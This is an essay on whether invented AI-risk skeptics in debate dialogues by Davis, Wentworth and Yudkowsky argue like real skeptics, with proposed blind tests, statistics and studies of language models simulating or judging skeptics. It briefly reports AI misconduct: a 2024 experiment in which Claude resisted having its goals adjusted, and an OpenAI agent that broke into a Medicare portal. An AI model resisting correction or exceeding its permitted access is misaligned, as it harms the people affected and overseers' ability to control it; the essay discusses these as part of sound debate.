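When Yudkowsky wrote lines for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky could reply. Nobody can reply on behalf of an invented skeptic without a real person's name, so the best evidence of whether the character argues like a real skeptic comes from readers who share the same doubts. Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* provides plenty of this evidence, because people on both sides commented on it at length. Its skeptic, Simplicia, and her opponent, Doomimir, met again in February 2024 in Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*.

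In a later review of the first dialogue, Davis wrote that Simplicia "isn't supposed to pass the ITT of anyone in particular". He hoped that writing both parts would produce a better argument than real people were having. He also thought Simplicia understood things that Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, did not. That makes her closer to a steelman than to a portrait of a real skeptic. She also voices some of Davis's own doubts about the pessimists' story. He found it liberating to give them to a character with a fool's name, because he didn't have to stake his reputation on them.

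### What Simplicia argues

Simplicia's main argument is that training an AI on examples of good behavior can make it behave well in situations the examples didn't cover. She starts from a transcript in which GPT-4 agrees to let its user shut it down, but her favorite evidence is a small neural network that learned to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. The network trains on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums and then has to answer the other 696 or so. Each of those answers could be any of 59 numbers, so there are about 59^696 possible sets of answers, more than 10^1,200, and the network finds the only correct one.

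Someone who only counted the possibilities would have called this hopeless. Simplicia thinks people worried about AI make the same mistake when they argue that a trained AI will almost certainly have a bad goal because nearly all possible goals are bad for humanity.

Doomimir answers that goodness, unlike a sum, has no single right answer. In the 2024 dialogue, Simplicia responds with messier cases. Two programs learned from different collections of text to represent English words as lists of numbers, and their lists looked nothing alike. But when researchers described each word by its closeness to a shared set of reference words, the results were extremely similar. Language seems to have enough structure to lead different programs to much the same solution, even though it isn't a well-defined problem like a sum.

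Simplicia also discusses a video game in which an AI learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the AI still ran to the right. She calls this a worrying clue, but points out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training rounds was enough to teach the right behavior. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure, since she would have to with a very powerful AI.

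Neither character wins. The first dialogue ends with both telling the audience that the wider AI community will have to work out which of them is right. In the second, Simplicia grants that training for goodness might fail where training for text and images succeeded, and asks for empirical evidence. Doomimir says he has some, but the doorbell rings and the dialogue ends before he can give it.

Readers praised this balance. One reviewer found no obvious villain and no obvious winner, but couldn't say whom Simplicia represented and concluded that she was Davis "in a Russian hat". Another called the second dialogue one of the most important posts yet written, because the divide between optimists and pessimists will affect which safety methods people try. The LessWrong curator who promoted the first dialogue felt that both sides were somewhat straw-manned, but still found it helpful. Most of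 this praise is for explaining the disagreement, which a character can do without resembling a real person.

### Conceding too early

Simplicia's most disputed concession comes just after Doomimir compares GPT-4 to a captive alien actress. She accepts that, according to certain theorems, the most powerful superintelligence possible will have a utility function, a score that an agent acts to maximize. She infers that obedience should break down somewhere on the way to that level of power. For example, a servant who enjoys taking orders and can control minds might make her bossier instead of simply doing what she originally wanted.

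The reader who protested that Simplicia "concedes too much" thought a superintelligence didn't have to be an agent. This reader argued that GPT-4 was much more intelligent than GPT-2 but no closer to wanting anything, because the extra intelligence went into predicting text. The reader suggested that the characters discuss whether an imaginary GPT-1000, a text predictor far beyond human ability, would be any more like an agent than GPT-4, and why. Another reader didn't think that having a utility function meant obedience would break down. So in one sentence, Simplicia gave up two points that people on her side would have defended.

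Other readers thought she was right to concede. One gave the example of a text containing a scrambled password, where the task is to recover the original. A person could have a computer try one password after another, or could pay the writer $5 to reveal it. This reader argued that a system that never thinks of such plans falls short of human intelligence, so agency is an ordinary part of intelligence. The first reader answered that a language model has to produce its guess immediately and can't do anything else first. That was a fair description of GPT-4 by itself, but developers have since built agents out of language models, including the OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal. A skeptic who made the first reader's objection today would have to say whether those agents have goals of their own.

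Some real skeptics would also grant what Simplicia grants. The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 project differed from the worried group mainly about the nearer future. Simplicia takes a similar line when she asks when obedience breaks down, under what conditions and in what kinds of system. The only evidence against her concession is two comments, and they show that some skeptics would have refused it, not that most would.

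In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia makes much the same point as the first reader. She tells Doomimir that his argument assumes a reasoner with its own goals has been dropped into the training process, whereas a language model is only the model. Doomimir replies, "For now." Despite her objection, Simplicia still concedes that there would be a superintelligence "at the end of time" that maximizes a utility function.

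She makes another concession that none of these readers complained about. Doomimir argues that evolution selected people only for passing on their genes, yet people came to want other things, and that AI will likewise depart from its training. She says the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent seems fine and disputes only the conclusion he draws from it. She argues that people still eat, make friends and tell stories as their ancestors did, and that AI developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training data. Barnett and colleagues, writing two years later, reject the analogy itself.

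| Subject | Simplicia | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution as a model of AI training | Accepts the analogy and disputes what follows from it. | Reject it, because evolution adjusts only the genome and training adjusts every parameter. |
| Parables | Prefers the mathematics of neural networks to parables about intelligence. | Complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables in place of evidence. |
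| Testing the case for danger | Asks for a testable prediction, then proposes setting hidden deception aside. | Ask for predictions about earlier systems that could turn out wrong. |
| Learning from mistakes | Her father trusted engineers to improve their designs step by step, and she thinks the same could work for AI. | Developers have made models more controllable by releasing them and fixing problems. |

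Simplicia anticipated much of what real skeptics later wrote. Where she differs from Barnett and colleagues, she is usually milder. When Doomimir says an AI might satisfy its inner drives in some horrible way, she agrees that this could definitely happen, but says she was claiming only that current methods aren't obviously doomed. A skeptic who puts the risk at a tenth of a percent claims far more. Yeomans found the same mildness in partisans who imitated their opponents.

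### Missing an available reply

John Wentworth, who largely takes Doomimir's side, invented Simon Strawman, the character who cites Davis's transcript as proof that GPT-4 accepts correction. Wentworth first posted Simon as a draft in the comments on Davis's dialogue, then expanded it into *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (2023). When Wentworth's own character insists that the transcript contains only words about a shutdown, Simon admits that the example had some problems and asks whether a better experiment would count.

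The reader who called Simon's position too weak had such an experiment ready, in which the tester gives the model a shutdown command and watches whether the model uses it. The reader also pointed out that many products have no off switch within the user's reach. Somebody who wants to stop a robot butler, or a chatbot running in a distant data center, may have to ask the AI to stop itself, so how the AI responds matters a great deal.

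Simon had even less excuse for missing this than the reader said. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia remarks that someone could connect GPT-4's output to a command line and have it shut itself off. Wentworth borrowed her transcript but left out this remark, which was her best point about it. In the expanded version, he added a second character, Gullible Strawman, who treats the transcript as a scene between two simulated people and makes the same mistake. Neither Simon nor Gullible Strawman proposes the reader's test.

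A foil may be as confused as real beginners are, and readers can tell from the names not to expect much. Still, another reader thought that what people say they would do is a good guide to what they do, and suggested measuring whether language models' answers predict their behavior too. Wentworth agreed that this would be useful to measure, but doubted that people's own answers predict their behavior very well. Their exchange was a better conversation than the one he had written. According to a later review, the top-rated comment on the expanded version complained about its hostile framing.

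Tests of models' behavior can also produce evidence against the skeptic's position. The same review cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, resisted having its goals adjusted. If Wentworth wrote the dialogue now, Simon would need an answer to that result.

Trapaucius, in Yudkowsky's *On Fleshling Safety* (October 2025), is another skeptic who misses a reply. He and Klurl are machines debating whether creatures of flesh are safe, and Trapaucius argues that they are. One reader suggested that he could have cited planetary motion. The example helps his case because astronomers can predict a planet's path from its past positions, even though countless other paths would fit those positions too. But the reader also thought that Klurl could answer this reply.

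If so, the omission deprives readers of Klurl's answer, which they would need before deciding that the doubter had run out of arguments, though it doesn't make Trapaucius's conclusion right. One comment about one reply is also much weaker evidence than the exchange over Simon, where the missing argument was already in the dialogue Wentworth was answering.

Authors can repair such gaps afterward. One reader of Davis's first dialogue said that Simplicia had missed the worrying part of her arithmetic example. The reader thought that even the simplest rules that fit an AI's training would lead it to kill everyone in new situations. Davis answered in Simplicia's voice. She granted that some programs predict text perfectly well and would kill everyone in unfamiliar conditions, but asked why training on text should produce one of them.

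### Disputing the wrong crux

Simon also spends the conversation on a point that his opponent's case doesn't depend on. Wentworth's character describes a better experiment, in which someone interrupts an AI agent, inserts a note that the user is trying to shut it down, and reads the plan it makes next. He expects the agent to cooperate, but he doesn't think this would settle much, because the most worrying problems don't show in visible behavior.

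Simon answers "Great!" and the two agree about what the experiment would find. But their real disagreement is over how much we can infer about more powerful systems from good behavior today, and Simon never discusses it. Barnett and colleagues would have started with that question, since they think people need specific evidence before they suspect an AI of hiding something.

A reader of Davis's first dialogue made a similar complaint about both characters but disliked Simplicia's position less. This reader thought the key question was how AI would become smarter. Language models learn from things people have written, so their abilities come with a kind of human approval. The reader agreed with Simplicia that obedience could last if developers keep using that method, but thought it might not if AI starts to discover its own ways of achieving things. Another reader doubted that the method was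 so limiting, since a similar model trained on protein sequences can design new working proteins that no human could have designed. The first reader replied that evolution had supplied the examples in that case.

In the dialogue, Doomimir says that learning to align systems that imitate people won't help with more powerful ones that work differently. Simplicia asks whether anybody needs those, and suggests that an army of cheap, clever and obedient AIs could help stop other people from building anything more dangerous. Doomimir calls the idea wildly implausible and moves on to what would happen if it came true. The reader blamed Doomimir for steering the conversation, but Davis chose to have Simplicia follow him.

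Setting a debate among machines or aliens makes this failure more likely. In *On Fleshling Safety*, creatures of flesh stand in for AI, and machines for the people who have to decide whether to worry about it. Trapaucius can dispute Klurl's conclusions about fleshlings, but it is harder for a character inside the story to object that fleshlings are a poor model of AI. That is the main objection of skeptics like Barnett and colleagues, who reject the comparison between evolution and training, and Trapaucius could argue brilliantly without raising it.

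The conversation between two aliens in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises the same difficulty. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares use parables like this one where the book needed evidence. Simplicia made a similar complaint in 2023, when she told Doomimir she would rather read about how neural networks work than listen to parables about the nature of intelligence.

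One reply to Barnett and colleagues was that logical arguments count as evidence too, and a conversation between aliens can contain one. Such an argument can show that two things are compatible, such as high intelligence and a desire for something people would find pointless. A skeptic who had thought this combination impossible would have to reconsider. But Barnett and colleagues mostly dispute how likely training is to produce such a mind, and the aliens' agreement isn't evidence of that likelihood. Another reply was that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so nobody can demonstrate them yet. This may explain why Yudkowsky and Soares turned to a parable, but it doesn't make the parable better evidence.

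Readers explicitly objected to Simplicia's concession and to Simon's weakness, but the evidence for this third failure is mostly indirect. Only one reader, the one who asked how AI would get smarter, complained about a dialogue's choice of crux. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing the characters with what Barnett and colleagues published.

### Is Doomimir a fair portrait?

Davis held Doomimir to a stricter standard than Simplicia. If Doomimir failed to match the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, Davis would consider that a serious flaw and want to fix it.

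Doomimir matches real believers in many places. A reviewer noted that he uses Yudkowsky's exact words and analogies. The alien actress analogy is certainly in character, since Yudkowsky once answered a question about the danger of language models by asking people to imagine capturing an extremely intelligent alien species and bombing it whenever its output missed the target. Wentworth continued Doomimir's argument in the comments, which, as the reviewer observed, people don't do for a straw man. But Wentworth also said that Davis hadn't covered the points Wentworth would have put first, and a character can misrepresent what believers emphasize even if they accept everything he says.

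One reader thought Davis would fail an ideological Turing test for one of the two sides. Doomimir had originally said that an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does, and the reader offered to bet that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares would bring up that idea in that context. Someone else disputed that the idea was an established fact. Davis deleted the phrase and asked whether the line was better. Yudkowsky, by contrast, did not change his Open Philanthropy character's lines after Karnofsky objected to them.

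Another reader wished Doomimir had answered Simplicia's point that the alien actress had goals before anyone made her act. This reader thought that attributing a language model's pleasantness to a hidden motive was even worse than attributing it to kind feelings toward people. Someone replied that very few people worried about AI believe this about current models. In the 2024 dialogue, Doomimir likewise tells Simplicia that he never claimed GPT-4 was deceiving anyone, and that he meant only that outward behavior doesn't reveal what a system is aiming at.

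Doomimir, the believer, also misses replies. A reader who had tested GPT-4 as part of a group reported that it usually agreed to be turned off when they simply asked. The group then tried a scenario in which only direct action could protect the user from an immediate threat. GPT-4 chose to act in eight of nine runs, and the ninth broke off before it finished. The group had adjusted the scenario several times, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 usually behaved. Still, Doomimir could have used it against Simplicia's transcript, but he instead questions whether surface behavior is worth studying at all.

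In the second dialogue, Doomimir overlooks a flaw in one of Simplicia's best examples. She says that a network can learn to read handwritten digits even if its training data contains twenty random labels for every correct one, and asks why mistakes by the people who rate an AI's answers should be more harmful. Twenty random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about two, so the correct digit, with about three, is still the most common. But Doomimir had been talking about raters who keep making the same mistake. If all twenty bad labels name the same wrong digit, it outnumbers the correct one twenty to one. This breaks a condition that Simplicia herself states, that the correct label must be more common than any wrong one. Doomimir replies only that her approach definitely won't work for goodness.

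Doomimir's certainty is the trait readers should be most careful about generalizing. The reviewer who found no villain joked that when half of AI models act nice, it doubles Doomimir's probability that they are nice, "from 0% to 0%". The arithmetic is right if a nice model always acts nice and any other model does so half the time, because nice behavior then doubles the odds. That would move someone from 1% to about 2% but leave someone who started at zero unchanged. Doomimir may fairly represent the most pessimistic people at Yudkowsky's institute. But Scott Alexander, who also worries about extinction, thinks it less likely than not, so he would have far more reason than Doomimir to care how the next model behaves.

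## How could a reader check an invented skeptic?

Most of the evidence about whether Simplicia argues like a real skeptic comes from readers who chose to comment, and people with a complaint may be more likely to comment. A blind test would ask skeptics who have no such reason to speak up. An organizer could mix one passage by the invented skeptic with five by real skeptics, then ask each of 30 self-described AI risk skeptics to pick the passage they think is invented.

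The six passages need to match in length, style and topic. If the character speaks in short bursts and the other passages come from long essays, judges can pick out the character without knowing anything about skeptics' views. Judges may also recognize a published essay or look it up, and an essay rarely answers the exact point the character has just heard. The organizer could instead show five skeptics the dialogue up to the character's turn and ask each for a reply of about the same length as the character's. All five replies should go into the test, because using only the best ones would make the character stand out for arguing badly.

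The organizer should leave the character's words alone, including any insults of the kind that Brand and colleagues edited out.

The judges and the real skeptics should hold roughly the same position as the invented character. A judge who shares Emily Bender's objection to the term "artificial intelligence" might mistake a sincere passage by Ege Erdil for a fake, because Erdil uses the vocabulary that Bender rejects. So the organizer should ask judges about their position before they read anything. The organizer should also exclude anyone who already knows the dialogue.

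Giving extra weight to confident judges would be a mistake. In the test of Democrats and Republicans that Experimental History describes, readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. They felt more confident when they judged a statement to be real, whether or not it was. Adam Mastroianni invites others to reuse the test's materials, but he collected his data before ChatGPT appeared. An organizer today would have to stop judges from pasting the passages into a chatbot.

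### How many correct picks are enough?

A judge who guesses among six passages is right one time in six, so 30 guessing judges will make five correct picks on average. Luck will sometimes produce more. If X is the number of correct picks, the chance of at least k is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(30, j) × (1/6)^j × (5/6)^(30−j)

where the sum runs over every j from k to 30, and C(30, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of 30.

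By this formula, judges who are guessing have about a 5.06% chance of making nine or more correct picks and about a 2.0% chance of making 10 or more. Researchers usually count a result as evidence against guessing if luck would produce it no more than 5% of the time. Nine correct picks narrowly miss that standard, so the threshold is 10.

| What the judges can do | Chance that one judge is right | Chance that at least 10 of 30 are right |
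|---|---|---|
| All of them guess | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| One in five recognizes the character and the rest guess | 33.3% | 57% |
| One in three recognizes the character and the rest guess | 44.4% | 92% |

The middle row shows why a score below 10 is not a pass. If one judge in five recognizes the character and the rest guess, a third of the judges will be right on average, but the test will detect the recognition only 57% of the time. The other 43% of the time, the score will be below 10. If every judge is guessing, a score below 10 is 98% likely, so getting one multiplies the odds in favor of guessing by only about 2.3.

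Even a score of exactly five, the number expected from guessing, doesn't show that every judge was guessing. If nearly one judge in five recognized the character and the rest guessed, the average chance of a correct pick would be 32%, and five or fewer correct picks would still happen about 5% of the time. More judges would help. With 60, the threshold is 16 correct picks, and the test detects recognition by one judge in five 89% of the time. Anyone claiming a pass should decide in advance how much recognition is acceptable, then recruit enough judges to rule out more than that.

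### Why one passage can't stand for a dialogue

The formula holds only if judges who can't tell the difference guess independently. But the judges all read the same passages, and if one passage sounds odd, many may pick it for that reason, whoever wrote it. Suppose 10 judges pick the character, nine pick the same real skeptic, and the other 11 picks are spread across the remaining four passages. The score reaches the threshold, yet the judges found a sincere person almost as suspicious as the character. The organizer can reduce this problem by giving each judge a different five passages from a larger pool and by testing several passages from the character.

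A reader also needs to check several passages, because a character can be faithful in most turns and badly wrong in a few. Suppose the skeptic in a dialogue speaks 20 times and says something no real skeptic would say in four of those turns. A reader who checks one turn at random will miss all four 80% of the time, and one who checks five will still miss all four 28% of the time.

It makes sense for the test to include the turns where the character grants a point or answers the author's best argument. Simplicia's disputed concession takes up very little of her first debate with Doomimir, and a test that used only her opening argument would have missed it. Somebody other than the author should choose the turns. A few judges should also read the whole dialogue, since judges who see only separate passages can't tell whether the character dropped an objection that a real skeptic would have come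 back to.

The test also needs a control, a passage the organizer deliberately writes as a caricature. Its skeptic might argue that no AI has ever disobeyed anyone and so none ever will. The same judges look for the caricature in a separate round, because in the same round it would draw most of the picks away from the character. If 24 of the 30 judges find the caricature but only five find the character, the low score is evidence that the character passes as a real skeptic. If only seven find the caricature, these judges would probably miss almost any fake.

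A crude caricature used as a control shows only that judges can catch crude mistakes. Yeomans found that partisans' imitations of their opponents tended to be too mild, so a second control should be a skeptic who is polite, sensible and far too ready to agree.

### Checks for one reader

Most readers won't recruit 30 skeptics, but one person can check a good deal in an evening. The reader can start by listing real skeptics' cruxes before reading the dialogue, then mark whether anyone mentions each one, whether the skeptic defends it, and whether the skeptic still holds it at the end. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the costs of delay would get only the first mark, because Supporter raises them and Opponent never takes them up.

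A character needs only the cruxes that belong to the position it represents. Some cruxes on the list conflict, so a skeptic who held them all would not resemble any real one. Barnett and colleagues remark that the people worried about AI have no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. Skeptics don't have one either, so a reader who takes the list from a single essay will mark down a character who represents a different camp. A character who holds the right crux but defends it very badly would also get full marks on this check.

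A reader can also cover the invented skeptic's next line and ask a real skeptic what they would say. The wording will differ, so the reader should compare whether each reply denies a premise, asks for evidence, grants the point or changes the subject. One answer shows only that someone would have replied that way, but a few answers can show more. If 60% of skeptics would grant a point, three skeptics chosen at random would all refuse only about 6% of the time. Three friends who discuss AI every week provide much weaker evidence than three strangers. People who have time to think may give a better answer than they would in conversation, which would make a realistic character look weak.

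If no skeptic is available, a reader can check the invented one against a published reply to the same argument. For example, when Doomimir compares training an AI with evolution, a reader can look up what Barnett and colleagues write about that comparison before reading Simplicia's answer.

A reader can also check who gets the last word on each objection. This shows where to look for a missing reply, though it can't show who is right. In Davis's second dialogue, for example, a doorbell ends the conversation before Simplicia can question Doomimir's evidence. An author can easily manipulate this check by giving the skeptic a feeble last word.

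All of these checks can test either fidelity or strength, depending on what the reader asks.

| Check | Question about fidelity | Question about strength |
|---|---|---|
| Blind test | Which passage is invented? | Which passage makes the best case? |
| List of cruxes | Does the character hold the cruxes of the camp it represents? | Does the author answer the crux that would do the most damage to the thesis? |
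| Covered line | What would you say next? | What is the best reply that anyone could make? |
| Last word | Would a real skeptic have stopped here? | Is there a good answer to the last thing anyone said? |
| Search for sources | Who has said this? | Has anyone published a better version? |

The right person to ask may depend on which standard the reader is applying. Only skeptics can say how they would reply to an argument, but someone worried about AI might know the best reply, because they have spent years trying to answer that reply. If they offer a strong reply that the dialogue leaves out, the reader learns that the dialogue is incomplete but still doesn't know whether skeptics argue that way.

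### Who said that Cotra held these views?

The simplest check to describe is to look for a named person who has stated each view that an author attributes to skeptics. Such a search can go wrong even when both sides of a dispute use the same tool, as in an online argument about Ajeya Cotra, whose report the fictional OpenPhil defends.

The argument began with a post on X by Rob Bensinger, who had recommended in 2022 that people normally aim to pass each other's ITTs. The post attributed a set of views to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and to a loosely described group around Open Philanthropy. Bensinger said they think vastly superhuman AI is coming soon but refuse to speculate about the new risks it may bring. He also said they expect skeptics of alignment to prove that it can't be done, and want everyone who is worried about AI to play down their concerns to avoid looking alarmist.

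Bensinger didn't name Cotra. One commenter took the group to include her and several of her former colleagues, and called most of the summary a straw man. Another, who was partly defending Bensinger, thought he mainly meant Anthropic's leaders and the people who now run the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, but added that Cotra had said things closer to the first and last of those views a few years earlier.

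Someone who remembered nothing like this asked ChatGPT to search Cotra's report, and then her other writings, for anything that fit, and concluded that it had found nothing. The closest matches were caveats. Cotra had called the report a work in progress that didn't represent Open Philanthropy's official view, and had asked people not to share it widely yet. In an interview, she had mentioned a concern that if the report looked too slick or official, it might increase interest in making AI more capable.

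The commenter who had made the claim read the same results differently, because ChatGPT's output had also included clear similarities to both views. The commenter then had ChatGPT reword the two views into versions that someone might plausibly endorse. With the new wording, its answer was a qualified yes for the first view and a strong yes for the second.

The rewording had changed the view ChatGPT was searching for, from one that worried people should play down their concerns to one that they should be selective and emphasize messages that preserve their credibility. A person could describe a danger in full and still choose her words carefully so that others believe her, so evidence that Cotra was careful is poor evidence that she wanted anyone to play down the risk.

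A search like this should produce quotations that the reader can judge in context, and the reader should keep to the claim's original wording while looking. One clear quotation would settle whether Cotra ever said such a thing. A failed search can't prove that she didn't, because the commenter was only about 75% sure that the views were in writing and thought they might have come up in conversations or private documents, which other readers can't check. An author who bases a skeptic's line on a private conversation should say so.

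A reader also can't begin searching until the author says who is supposed to hold the view. In this argument, commenters spent much of their time disputing whom Bensinger had meant. He later apologized for describing the group in a confusing and sloppy way, and for mixing sarcastic criticism into his summary of their views. The commenter who had partly defended him thought a summary written to expose contradictions needn't pass an ITT, but that it would have been better to say so. An author could put such a notice at the top of a dialogue.

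### Can a language model play the skeptic?

A reader who knows no skeptics could ask a language model to play one. Its training data includes more writing by skeptics than most people will ever read, and the reader can ask it as many questions as they like. But the model may produce a stereotype.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models basic facts about real people, such as their age, sex, education and, for Americans, politics. They asked the models to answer survey questions as those people would, then compared the results with a simple table of the most common answers among real people with the same characteristics. On American social attitudes, no model was more accurate than the table. On values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

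The models also greatly exaggerated how well people's identities predict their answers. Politics explains only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models stereotyped people at least as strongly as the smallest one. The overall spread of answers was often reasonable, so someone who checked only that could have missed the problem.

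A reader who asks for "a libertarian economist who doubts AI risk" may therefore get the views people expect libertarian economists to hold. Real skeptics, such as Matthew Butterick, often have a less predictable mix of views. But Chen and colleagues tested only short lists of personal facts and limit their conclusions to that method. Their models were also weaker than today's best.

Giving a model more information about a skeptic, such as everything they have published, may make its imitation less realistic. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) tested something similar with users who discuss politics online. Models with little information often failed to resemble the real users. When models had more of a user's writing, their imitations were more coherent but less realistic, because they exaggerated the user's traits. The models caricatured right-leaning users more than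 left-leaning ones. A simulated Steven Pinker might likewise repeat his best-known arguments in every answer, making the imitation recognizable but less realistic.

A model can also reach a person's conclusion for reasons the person wouldn't give. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared people's explanations of their preferences with simulated ones. The explanations differed whether or not the preferences matched. People often mentioned their feelings, and some complained about unfamiliar or confusing wording, while the models took the wording at face value. That study was about design, but the same habit would matter in a dialogue about AI, because Bender's objection begins with the wording of the question, and a simulated skeptic who accepts that wording will never raise it.

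Averaging the answers of many simulated skeptics doesn't show whether each one is realistic, because exaggerations in opposite directions can cancel out. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) describes earlier research in which the average simulated answer to questions about political feelings resembled the average human answer, even though the simulated members of each political group were more partisan than real ones.

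A simulated skeptic may also give in too easily, because by the middle of a dialogue the model has received several pages of the author's best arguments. *MillStone* (2025) measures the effect of such material by comparing the positions models take after reading balanced arguments with those they take after reading only one side. A reader could run a small version of this test by asking a model for the skeptic's next line twice, once with the dialogue alone and once with an essay by a real skeptic added. If the model concedes only when given the dialogue alone, the concession probably reflects what it has just read.

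Models are more useful for testing the strength of the skeptic's arguments, because the quality of a reply doesn't depend on who thought of it. A model that can solve famous mathematical problems may well find an objection that the author missed. The reader can then ask a real skeptic whether they would raise it, or present it openly as a new argument.

A simulated skeptic's persuasiveness is weak evidence that real skeptics use its arguments. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss policy issues with models. When the researchers told a model to argue for one side, voters' attitudes moved more than 10 percentage points further toward that side than in ordinary conversations, which had no detectable effect. A model told to play a skeptic may likewise persuade people simply because someone told it to argue.

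### Can a language model be the judge?

A model could read the dialogue and judge whether the skeptic is realistic, rather than play the skeptic itself. In an early attempt in May 2024, Mastroianni and his colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions as their human readers, along with 48 of the statements by real and pretended partisans. GPT-4 was even more inclined than people to believe the writers, and accepted a plainly mocking statement as sincere. Current models are much more capable and might do better, but they have another relevant weakness.

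Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested whether models shift toward the political position that a user's question suggests, which they call ideological mimicry. They asked ten models about ten disputed political topics, wording the same underlying question in different ways, such as with "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". They also wrote questions that started from opposing assumptions, such as that immigrants put pressure on public services or that they help the economy grow.

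Changing the disputed words reversed which side a model's answer favored in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. The closed models varied widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna's answers switched sides in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5's in at most 0.9%.

Models' answers to questions worded for opposite sides differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale when only the disputed words changed, and by 1.14 points when the assumptions changed. The second figure is harder to interpret because the opposing assumptions were separate claims, and a model may have been responding sensibly to the one it was given. The models also adjusted to the user. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points, and those of the open-weight model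 Qwen 3.6 27B differed by 1.48 points.

None of the topics was AI risk, but a question about an invented skeptic can easily contain the same kinds of hints. "Is this skeptic a straw man?" and "Does this character fairly represent the skeptics?" suggest different answers, and an author who adds "I wrote this dialogue" gives the model another hint. If wording mattered as much here as it did for politics, a reader who asked about 20 of the character's lines both ways would see an open-weight model change its verdict on three or four of them and a closed model on about one.

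In another dispute over one of Bensinger's summaries, a critic reported that Claude had the same impression of it. Without knowing how the critic put the question, nobody can tell whether Claude was giving an independent judgment or repeating the critic's. A reader can guard against this by asking in both wordings, leaving out who wrote the dialogue and what the reader thinks of it, and keeping only the verdicts that stay the same. Repeating the question in the same wording adds very little, since Aldahoul and colleagues found that models set to give stable answers nearly always gave the same answer again.

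A reader also can't rely much on a model's general reputation for balance. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the positions of 43 models with those of American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. A model could be even-handed about most politics and still favor one side on AI risk.

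Different models may also classify the same text differently. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three models as judges to score free-text answers as for, against or neutral. Any two judges put 70% to 78% of the open-weight models' answers in the same category, but only 40% to 58% of the closed models' answers. On a sample of 200 answers from open-weight models, the judges' median score fell on the same side as the human consensus 80.5% of the time. This was enough to establish that wording mattered, since the effect appeared with every judge, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants a verdict on a single line. Deciding whether a line sounds like a real skeptic is probably harder than deciding which side it supports.

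Before relying on a model, a reader can test it on passages of known origin, half written by real skeptics and half invented. The real ones should be unpublished, because the model may recognize published ones from its training. Suppose it labels 18 of 20 real passages as real, but also 15 of 20 invented ones. When it then labels a new passage as real, the odds that a real skeptic could have written it rise by a factor of only about 1.2. If it had labeled only six of the invented passages as real, the odds would triple.
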